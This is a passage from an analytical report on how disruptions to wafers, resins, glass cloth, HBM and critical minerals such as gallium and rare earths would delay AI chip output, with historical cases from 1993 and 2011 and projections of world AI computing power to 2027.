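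Shirakawa specialized in 300-millimeter wafers, which flash memory and DRAM makers needed most. In early April, analysts told the Los Angeles Times that there seemed to be enough of these wafers to last through May. One of them, Akira Minamikawa of iSuppli, didn't expect the plant to recover fully until October.

Shin-Etsu resumed partial production on April 20, 40 days after the earthquake, and aimed to return to its earlier output by late June or July, according to CHEManager's *Shin-Etsu Aims To Lift Output At Quake-Hit Plant By Late June* (2011). Solar Power Management's *MEMC resumes wafer production in Japan* (2011) reported that MEMC had also restarted its plant and was aiming for full 300-millimeter production by mid-May.

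If Shirakawa's output rose steadily from zero on April 20 to normal at the end of June, the plant lost about 75 days of production, or about 15 days of world wafer supply. The analysts' forecast implied that stocks could replace the missing wafers for 81 days, from March 11 to the end of May. By this rough estimate, the stocks would have been just large enough to cover the loss, even if no other plant had made extra wafers.

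Stocks only narrowly lasted. If the plant had instead recovered steadily until the start of October, it would have lost about 122 days of production and stocks would have run out. Other plants would have had to fill a gap equal to about eight days of world wafer supply.

Other plants did help. Shin-Etsu said it was shipping wafers made before the earthquake and would use its other wafer plants around the world (Evertiq, 2011). Some competitors also had spare capacity. The German wafer maker Siltronic used only 74% of its capacity in 2011, according to Wacker's *Production Output Up 24 Percent*, although weak demand late in the year lowered that average.

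Solid State Technology's *Silicon wafer shipments ride out Japan disaster* (2011) reported that world wafer shipments rose 5% in the second quarter of 2011, from 2,287 million square inches to 2,392 million. On the same assumptions, Shirakawa's closure should have removed about 12% of that quarter's supply. Wafer makers therefore replaced all the missing wafers, at least in total.

Shipments differ from production because they include wafers from the makers' own stocks. Some of the increase may also have come from nervous chipmakers buying more than they used. Small companies can also face shortages that a world total doesn't show. Grace Semiconductor, a contract chipmaker in Shanghai, told the Los Angeles Times that two-thirds of its wafers came from Japan, while analysts expected Shin-Etsu to supply large customers such as Toshiba and TSMC first.

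Chip output fell in 2011 mainly because the earthquake damaged fabs. Renesas's Naka factory was one of the worst hit. In June, Renesas (2011) said it expected the factory's shipments to return to their earlier level by the end of September, more than six months after the earthquake. After the 2021 fire at the same factory, production recovered in 14 weeks.

If some fabs had run out of blank wafers at the beginning of June 2011, their customers would have noticed in about October, given the usual lag between starting a wafer and finishing its chips. By then, demand was so weak that Siltronic was cutting production, so a small loss of chips could easily have gone unnoticed, but a large one is hard to reconcile with the shipment figures.

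### A resin with a much shorter delay

The same earthquake stopped production of BT resin, a heat-resistant plastic used in the substrates under many memory and phone chips. Mitsubishi Gas Chemical made about half of the world's supply, much of it at a damaged plant in Fukushima. The company restarted the plant in stages and planned to return to full production in May.

Although the wafer plants got more attention, the resin shortage could have reduced chip output sooner. A packaging company that runs out of substrates has to stop mounting dies at once, even if it has plenty of dies. If packaging companies and their suppliers had held one month of stock and lost half of their resin supply, they would have run out in about the second week of May, close to the planned recovery. There was no widespread halt in packaging.

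In July 1993, an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan, stopped a line that made 50% to 60% of the world's supply of another packaging resin. Memory prices jumped because buyers feared a shortage, but Sumitomo restarted the line in time to prevent one. A price jump after an accident can therefore be a poor guide to how much output will fall.

### Wafer stocks in 2026

Chipmakers' wafer stocks vary widely over time. SEMI found that stocks in Japan, measured in days of use, fell to a record low in the second half of 2017 and stayed there. Earlier periods of low stocks had never lasted more than six months. With stocks this low, an earthquake like the one in 2011 would have been much more dangerous to chip output in 2018.

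In early 2026, there was a surplus of wafers for many products. According to a transcript published by Stock Alarm, SUMCO's chairman, Mayuki Hashimoto, told investors that makers of logic chips were still buying more wafers than they used. Long-term contracts helped keep their purchases high. SUMCO didn't say how many months of stock these chipmakers had.

Most of the surplus was in wafers for older processes. Hashimoto said wafers for the newest ones were "selling like hot cakes", and memory makers had much less excess stock to work off. Average wafer stocks across the industry would therefore overstate how long an AI chip fab could keep running without new deliveries.

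The surplus has since shrunk. SEMI (2026) said after the first quarter that chipmakers were using up their wafer stocks, though the recovery was uneven. In May, Semicon Alpha described customers' stocks as persistently high but leveling off at memory chipmakers. By the time SUMCO reported its second-quarter results, its 300-millimeter wafer shipments had reached a record, and some customers were adding to their stocks because they worried about supply (Quartr, *Sumco (3436) Q2 2026 earnings summary*, 2026).

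World silicon wafer shipments reached 3,756 million square inches in the third quarter, 13.4% more than a year earlier (Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens*, 2026). In November, wafer makers saw the first signs of tight supply, but prices were still too low for them to sign new long-term contracts (Morningstar's *SUMCO Corp Analysis*).

These changes would make a repeat of 2011 harder to absorb. Losing 75 days of production at a plant with 20% of the market would still reduce world supply by about 15 days of wafer production. Fabs with large stocks of older wafers would barely be affected. A leading-edge fab with only two weeks of wafers in stock might lose output if its main supplier closed, because other wafer makers would have little spare capacity for the most advanced wafers.

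### China's controls on gallium and germanium

Export bans are a better test of what happens when stocks run low than earthquakes and storms are, because a government can keep a ban in place for as long as it likes, while the owners of a damaged plant want to reopen it. China makes nearly all of the world's newly produced gallium, more than half of its germanium and most of its refined rare earths, a group of 17 metals.

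| Start | What China restricted | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Gallium and germanium: license required for every destination | In force |
| December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials such as synthetic diamond: general ban on exports to the US | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| December 2024 | Goods with military uses: ban on exports to US military users | In force |
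| April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium: license required | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, some processing technology, and some foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

Specialized fabs use gallium in chips for radio signals, lasers and power supplies, but ordinary silicon processors and memory do not contain it. A gallium shortage would therefore affect the supply of chips for phone radios and data center optical links long before it affected the supply of AI processors. Germanium goes into optical fiber and infrared lenses, and advanced fabs use small amounts of it, as a gas, to make some transistors switch faster.

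When licensing began in August 2023, China's recorded exports of both metals fell to almost nothing for a month. Buyers had stocked up in advance, and shipments resumed as officials approved licenses. The ban on sales to the United States lasted about 11 months, until China suspended it in November 2025. An interruption that long would have used up most ordinary stocks.

Even so, no large chipmaker is known to have stopped production because of the ban. American buyers could still get metal from recyclers and from producers in other countries, and some Chinese metal reached them indirectly. Many also bought finished gallium arsenide wafers from abroad instead of the metal. The case shows that the industry could cope with a ban aimed at one country, but it is much weaker evidence about a ban on all exports, which would also have closed most of the indirect routes.

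The price of gallium in Europe more than doubled between mid-2023 and mid-2025, and germanium rose from under $1,500 a kilogram to almost $5,000 by September 2025. Chipmakers can afford such prices because they use so little. A 150-millimeter gallium arsenide wafer contains about 30 grams of gallium, so a rise from $300 to $700 a kilogram adds about $12 to the wafer's cost, not counting waste.

In August 2026, tighter Chinese mineral controls were still one of several causes of rising prices for deposition targets, tungsten hexafluoride and other materials, according to *Semiconductor material prices surge across silicon wafers, specialty gases and advanced packaging* (Chen, 2026).

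China has been renewing its concessions for short periods. On November 24, 2026, it extended the suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony by two months (Wang, 2026, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items*). The separate ban on supplying the American military stayed in place (Global Times, 2026, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*). American buyers have a reason to stockpile before the suspension ends on January 27. Because the metals keep well, two months of heavy buying could protect buyers for much longer.

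### Rare earths in chipmaking machines

Rare earths matter to fabs mainly because chipmaking machines contain them. The motors that position wafers in a scanner contain strong permanent magnets, and dysprosium and terbium help these magnets keep their strength when hot. Vacuum pumps and wafer-handling robots also use magnets. Yttrium oxide coats the inside of many etch chambers and protects them from the plasma.

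Carmakers lost output quickly when they ran short of rare-earth magnets. China began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths in April 2025. Within about two months, Ford had closed a Chicago factory for a week and Suzuki had stopped making its Swift model in Japan. Carmakers need new magnets for every car, so they can keep producing only until their stock of parts runs out.

A magnet shortage would affect a fab mainly by delaying new machines. If toolmakers and their suppliers have six months' worth of magnets and finished motors, and a machine takes six months to build and test after the motors go in, deliveries would stop 12 months after the magnet supply is cut. With another six months for installation and qualification and about five months to make the first chips, customers would first notice a loss of chip supply after about 23 months.

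On these assumptions, a complete cut in April 2025 would not have affected the supply of chips until March 2027, so the fact that fabs kept running through 2026 is almost no evidence of whether toolmakers could manage without Chinese rare earths. Machine deliveries would show the effect sooner. A complete cut would have stopped them around April 2026, but ASML was planning to build more EUV machines in 2026 than it sold in 2025. Toolmakers must still have had magnets, whether bought under Chinese licenses, bought from other producers or drawn from larger stocks than assumed here.

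An yttrium shortage could reach fabs sooner through spare parts. Fabs regularly replace parts coated with yttrium oxide or send them out for a new coating. If a fab and its suppliers had six months of coated parts and could get no more yttrium, etch chambers would start going out of service after about six months. Yttrium oxide cost about $6 a kilogram in Europe at the start of 2025 and well over $100 by the end of the year. Despite warnings about chip production, no large fab is known to have stopped, probably because each part needs only a thin coating and toolmakers could pay almost any price for the oxide.

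The controls China announced in October 2025 targeted the chip industry more directly. They called for case-by-case review of rare earth exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometers or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, and the machines that produce them. They also covered some goods made outside China with Chinese rare earths, which could have included a Japanese magnet in a Dutch scanner. Most of the controls had not yet taken effect when Presidents Xi and Trump met in South Korea and China agreed to suspend them for a year.

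On November 9, 2026, China extended that suspension to January 10, 2027, while the two governments negotiated a longer trade deal, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. The suspended rules would add holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the controlled list, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The licenses introduced in April 2025 are still required.

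If the suspension ended in January and China then refused every license for chipmaking machines, toolmakers with the assumed stocks could keep delivering until about January 2028. Chip output would start to fall short of plans around the end of 2028. Those two years would give toolmakers time to find other magnets or redesign their motors, and governments time to negotiate, so the ban might never have its full effect on chip output.

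## Memory, packaging and the supply of finished AI chips

An AI accelerator needs processors, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the advanced packaging that joins them. A shortage of quartz, helium or photoresist limits the supply of processors or HBM, while a shortage of substrates or resin limits packaging. AI uses a much larger share of the world's HBM and advanced packaging than of its advanced processor wafers, so phone makers can absorb much of a wafer shortage, but an HBM shortage mostly affects AI.

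### From each stage to shipment

Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the processor dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that CoWoS packaging happens about 8 weeks before. Packagers need the HBM before they start, so the memory has to arrive at least 8 weeks before shipment.

The 16-week figure is a single point in a process that takes months. Based on the cycle times given earlier, a processor wafer enters the fab 22 to 29 weeks before shipment and leaves it 9 to 12 weeks before shipment. A shortage of blank wafers would therefore take longer than 16 weeks to reduce shipments, and a shortage of photoresist would take less time.

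Making HBM dies, stacking them and testing the stacks takes roughly half a year. A cut in wafer starts at an HBM fab would therefore reduce accelerator shipments after about eight months, while a fire that destroyed finished stacks would reduce shipments after about two months.

### A 30% cut at each stage

The four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity in 2025, but only about 12% of its 3- to 5-nanometer wafers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives a lower CoWoS share of 80–85% for late 2025, after TSMC had expanded capacity.

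If the supply of a component falls by 30% and the manufacturer cuts every customer equally, AI chip production falls by 30%, whichever component it is. If the manufacturer serves AI customers first, AI chip production doesn't fall until the cut exceeds other customers' share of the supply. Beyond that point, it falls by (c − (1 − a)) ÷ a, where a is AI customers' share and c is the cut, both as fractions of the original supply.

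| Component | AI's share | Shipments fall after | AI's loss if AI comes first | Other users' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3- to 5-nanometer wafers, 2025 | 12% | 16 weeks | 0 | 34% |
| 3-nanometer wafers, 2026 | 60% | 16 weeks | 0 | 75% |
| 3-nanometer wafers, 2027 forecast | 86% | 16 weeks | 19% | 100% |
| CoWoS, late 2025 | 80–85% | 8 weeks | 13–18% | 100% |
| HBM, 2025 | 90% | At least 8 weeks | 22% | 100% |

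The table probably understates the losses for HBM and CoWoS, because many of the "other users" also make AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* doesn't track Meta, Microsoft or Huawei. Taking HBM from them to protect Nvidia would shift the loss within the AI industry without reducing it.

Stocks of HBM can keep a temporary shortage from reducing output. A packager with four weeks' supply in stock could make up a 30% shortfall for about 13 weeks (4 ÷ 0.3). Without that stock, and if every customer's supply were cut by the same percentage, a company that normally ships 100,000 accelerators a week would ship 390,000 fewer over those 13 weeks.

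HBM also stores well, so buyers can stockpile it before a ban. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, as new American controls took effect. At eight stacks per chip, that would be enough for almost 900,000 accelerators.

A fab can favor AI chips only if it acts early enough. It can reserve scarce photoresist for AI wafers, but if an accident ruins AI wafers already on the line, their replacements won't ship for five to seven months.

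AI customers buy large, expensive chips and have driven most of TSMC's growth, so TSMC has good reason to favor them. Chiam, Xie and Wang wrote in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (March 2026) that these customers were already getting clear priority over consumer electronics. They estimated that moving 25% of the year's 437,000 3-nanometer smartphone wafers to AI would yield about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin processors or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7 chips. Each chip would still need HBM and packaging.

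### AI's larger share of wafers in late 2026

AI's use of advanced wafers has grown quickly because all the main accelerator families are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometer process. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of that process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Part of the increase over Epoch AI's 12% figure comes from counting more types of chips, because Chiam and colleagues include the processors and networking chips that surround accelerators in a data center and Epoch AI does not.

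AI uses a smaller share of all advanced wafers than of 3-nanometer wafers. TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity reached 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026). That is about 2 million a year, of which AI would use 1.2 million. Epoch AI estimated the supply of 3- to 5-nanometer wafers for 2025's chips at 3.2 to 3.5 million. If that supply then grew by 18%, as SEMI forecast for advanced processes, it is now about 4 million, and AI's 3-nanometer wafers make up 30% of it.

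Many AI chips still use the older 5-nanometer family. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported that Vera Rubin, Nvidia's 3-nanometer platform, brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended in October. Nvidia's total data center revenue that quarter was $107.6 billion. If AI chips on the older process use as many wafers as all AI chips did in 2025, AI's share of advanced wafers rises to about 40%.

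For Rubin, the 60% figure matters more, because wafers from a 5-nanometer line can't be used for 3-nanometer chips. TSMC could still shield AI chips from a 30% cut in 3-nanometer wafers in 2026, but phone and PC makers would lose three quarters of their 3-nanometer supply. If the 2027 forecast is right, phone and PC makers won't have enough of these wafers that year to absorb a cut of that size. Some phone chips are moving to TSMC's newer 2-nanometer process, so AI companies may later be able to take 2-nanometer wafers from phone makers.

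The industry also has little spare capacity to catch up after a disruption. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that all three were still in short supply. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its 3-nanometer lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of the year. TSMC can't add many machines until it builds more clean rooms to hold them.

Packaging capacity has grown faster. TSMC could package 65,000 to 75,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2025, and TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites a TrendForce projection of 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026. TrendForce expects the supply gap to narrow from about 20% to 10% over the year. Some customers can use other packaging companies, such as ASE and Amkor, or Intel's competing EMIB technology. A 30% loss of CoWoS would therefore probably reduce chip output less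 than a 30% loss of HBM, at least for chips already qualified with another packaging supplier.

### Taking memory from phones and PCs

HBM is a form of DRAM, so the effect of a disruption at a memory fab depends on which step it hits. Based on figures from Chiam and colleagues, HBM makes up about 9% of DRAM demand measured in bits. It needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit as other DRAM, so it uses roughly a quarter of DRAM wafers. If a helium shortage forced memory makers to start 30% fewer DRAM wafers, they could maintain HBM output by making 40% less of other DRAM. Cutting other production wouldn't help if they lost the machines that stack and test HBM, which other DRAM doesn't need.

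Memory makers also have less reason to favor AI customers than TSMC does. Ordinary DRAM is now so expensive that it is about as profitable as HBM sold under existing contracts, or more so, so AI companies would have to pay more to get extra HBM. The three producers are effectively sold out, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines.

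If shipments of phones and other consumer devices fell 25%, the wafers freed could supply about 20% to 27% of the year's HBM demand. Chiam and colleagues calculate that the fall would free memory equal to nearly 80% of that demand, but the same wafers would yield only a third to a quarter as many bits of HBM.

Designers could instead put less memory in each accelerator. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM in 12-die stacks. Eight-die stacks would reduce this to 192 gigabytes and require a third fewer dies, enough to offset a 30% die shortage. The number of accelerators would not fall, but each would handle large AI models less well. This would not help with a shortage of stacks, because each accelerator would still need the same number of them.

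### Substrates and glass cloth

An AI chip's substrate has a stiff core of glass cloth and resin. Manufacturers build up layers of insulating film and copper wiring on each side. The usual film is ABF, and nearly all of it comes from the Japanese company Ajinomoto. The film's resin is only partly cured, so it has to stay cold and lasts only months. Borecraft's *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power* (2026), an AI-assisted blog post, cites trade reports that substrates made with this film are in short supply and that buyers are signing long-term contracts.

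The cloth is harder to get. Silicon expands very little when heated, so a large package can warp or crack if the substrate beneath the chip expands much more. Substrate makers therefore use T-glass, a cloth that expands by only 2.8 parts per million for each degree. The Japanese company Nittobo makes about 90% of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains*.

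Borecraft cites an estimate that the supply of high-end glass cloth would fall more than 40% short of demand in the second half of 2026. The estimate measures unmet demand rather than lost production. Nittobo is selling more than before, but buyers want even more, and some may have inflated their orders. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon have already booked most of Nittobo's best cloth for the year, according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B* (2026). Apple, which needs the cloth for phones, reportedly sent executives to Japan to negotiate for a share.

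| Expected date | Change in glass-cloth supply |
|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Nittobo begins to expand T-glass capacity |
| Mid-2027 | Earliest easing of the shortage, according to TrendForce |
| Late 2027 | Earliest easing, according to other analysts |
| March 2028 | Nittobo's capacity in Taiwan reaches twice its 2025 level |
| 2028 | Nittobo introduces a cloth that expands about 30% less |
| Year ending March 2029 | Nittobo's total T-glass capacity reaches three times its level of three years earlier |

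The shortage seems more likely to end on the later dates. Tripling capacity in three years means growing it by 44% a year, while CoWoS capacity is on course to grow by more than 80% in 2026 alone. Packages are also getting larger. Nittobo's president, Hisanobu Hayashi, said that "even this expansion will not be enough."

Companies rarely publish their stocks of cloth or substrates, so any estimate of the delay after an accident at Nittobo depends on assumptions. Suppose the companies between Nittobo and the chip packager hold a total of ten weeks of stock, turning cloth into a finished substrate takes 12 weeks, and the packager attaches the substrate four weeks before the chip ships. If Nittobo stopped production and supply fell by 90%, the stock would last 11 weeks and accelerator shipments would fall after about 27 weeks. Shipments would fall sooner after a loss of HBM, but new cloth suppliers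 might need more than six months to expand and qualify.

### The resin explosion of 1993

Packagers also use epoxy resins to seal chips and to fill the gap beneath them. The explosion at Sumitomo Chemical's Niihama plant on July 4, 1993, cut off more than half the world's supply of one of these resins, which Sumitomo estimated was in about 80% of all chips. Sumitomo had a one-month stockpile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Explosion Destroys Tokyo Semiconductor-Material Factory* (1993).

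Spot prices for memory rose almost immediately by at least 30%, and some doubled. Five distributors quoted $65 to $72 for a one-megabyte module that had cost $33 early the week before, according to Tech Monitor. Large computer makers had plenty of memory in stock, so the increase mainly hurt small companies that built a few dozen machines a day.

No chipmaker could have run out of resin that quickly. Tech Monitor later reported that most companies had one or two months' supply. If a company had one month's supply, its supplier had another, and 60% of deliveries stopped, the resin would have lasted until mid-October. That matches a warning from Hitachi, which expected to use up its stocks after October.

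Sumitomo gained more time by buying resin from its competitors, which had been running well below capacity. It soon arranged to replace over half its usual output. This reduced the world shortfall to 30% or less, so the same two months of stock would have lasted until late January 1994.

Reopening an old plant was less attractive. Dow Chemical had stopped making the resin in 1991 because it was losing money, and restarting would have cost $3 million to $5 million. Dow wanted Sumitomo to commit to buying five years' output, but Sumitomo was reluctant.

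Tech Monitor reported that the less damaged of Sumitomo's two production lines might restart by December, and it did. The American chipmakers' association then declared the threat over, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted*. The association expected world chip sales to grow by 29% that year, so any loss of output must have been small, although higher prices account for part of that growth.

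The association also suspected that worried customers had ordered extra chips. Its members received $112 of new orders for every $100 of chips they shipped in July, but only $100 by October. StorageNewsletter later argued that the explosion worsened a memory shortage that was already developing. That account gives the wrong year and puts the lost supply at over 90%, but a tight market would help explain why prices reacted so strongly.

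The chip industry might not cope as well with the loss of T-glass today. The resin was a standard product, and several companies had idle capacity to make it. Nittobo has few competitors that match its quality, and its customers already want more cloth than it can produce. The loss of BT resin in 2011 is a closer parallel because one company made half the supply, but that company's plant recovered within about two months.

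### From chip shipments to working computers

A drop in chip production may take several more weeks to reach data centers, because designers and server makers hold inventory. Nvidia had revenue of $57.0 billion and a gross margin of 73.4% in the quarter to October 2025, so the products it sold cost it about $15 billion. Its inventory at the time was worth about $20 billion, or 17 weeks of sales at cost. Much of this was memory and unfinished chips. If a third was finished products, Nvidia could have kept shipping for about six weeks without any new ones.

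A year later, Nvidia's revenue had doubled and its quarterly cost of sales was about $29 billion, so it would need almost twice as much inventory to cover the same period. Its commitments to buy from suppliers also rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That is more than three years of purchases at the current rate, but commitments only reserve future output, which Nvidia can't ship until its suppliers have made it.

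Chips may also sit idle for lack of buildings and electricity. Borecraft cites an estimate that 30–50% of the data center capacity planned for 2026 will slip to 2028. Suppose a cloud company receives 100,000 chips a week and can power up only 80,000. After ten weeks it has 200,000 idle chips. If deliveries then fall by 30%, to 70,000 a week, it can use the idle chips to keep installing 80,000 a week for another 20 weeks.

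Chips already in data centers keep running even if production falls. The usual measure of their total computing power is the H100-equivalent, which compares each chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. The company figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* add up to sales of about 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025.

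Quarterly sales of AI chips have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If that growth continues through 2026, cumulative sales will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, including 11 million in the last quarter. As a rough check, Google's chips made up 22% of sales at the end of 2025, and the 2 million H100-equivalents of them shipped in the third quarter of 2026 are also 22% of projected sales for that quarter.

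The table starts from 50 million at the end of 2026 and assumes that owners retire 2% of their computing power each quarter. In the "Wafer starts stop" column, fabs start no new wafers for AI chips from January 1, 2027, but chips already in production keep shipments on plan for six months.

| End of quarter | No disruption | Shipments 30% lower | Wafer starts stop | Shipments stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
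| Q4 2026 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Q1 2027 | 63 | 59 | 63 | 49 |
| Q2 2027 | 80 | 70 | 80 | 48 |
| Q3 2027 | 101 | 85 | 78 | 47 |
| Q4 2027 | 127 | 103 | 77 | 46 |

*World AI computing power, in millions of H100-equivalents.*

If wafer starts stop, the world's total AI computing power grows normally until the middle of 2027 and then shrinks slowly. At the end of 2027, it is over 50% higher than when wafer starts stopped, but 40% lower than it would have been without the stoppage. If it shrinks by 2% a quarter, it would take almost six more years to fall back to 50 million.

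A 30% cut in shipments never reduces total computing power, which still doubles in a year instead of growing 2.5-fold. The total ends the year 19% lower than planned because so much of it comes from new chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that total computing power tripled in 2025, which means that chips installed that year supplied two thirds of it.

Owners would probably retire fewer chips in a shortage. Rental prices for Nvidia's Hopper chips were still rising in March 2026, when the chips were almost two generations old, according to Chiam and colleagues. If owners retired no chips, the total would be 50 million a year after shipments stopped, rather than 46 million.

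The totals may understate how much AI companies would lose. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. If newer chips account for much of that difference, a halt in shipments would slow the growth of agent capacity more than the table suggests.
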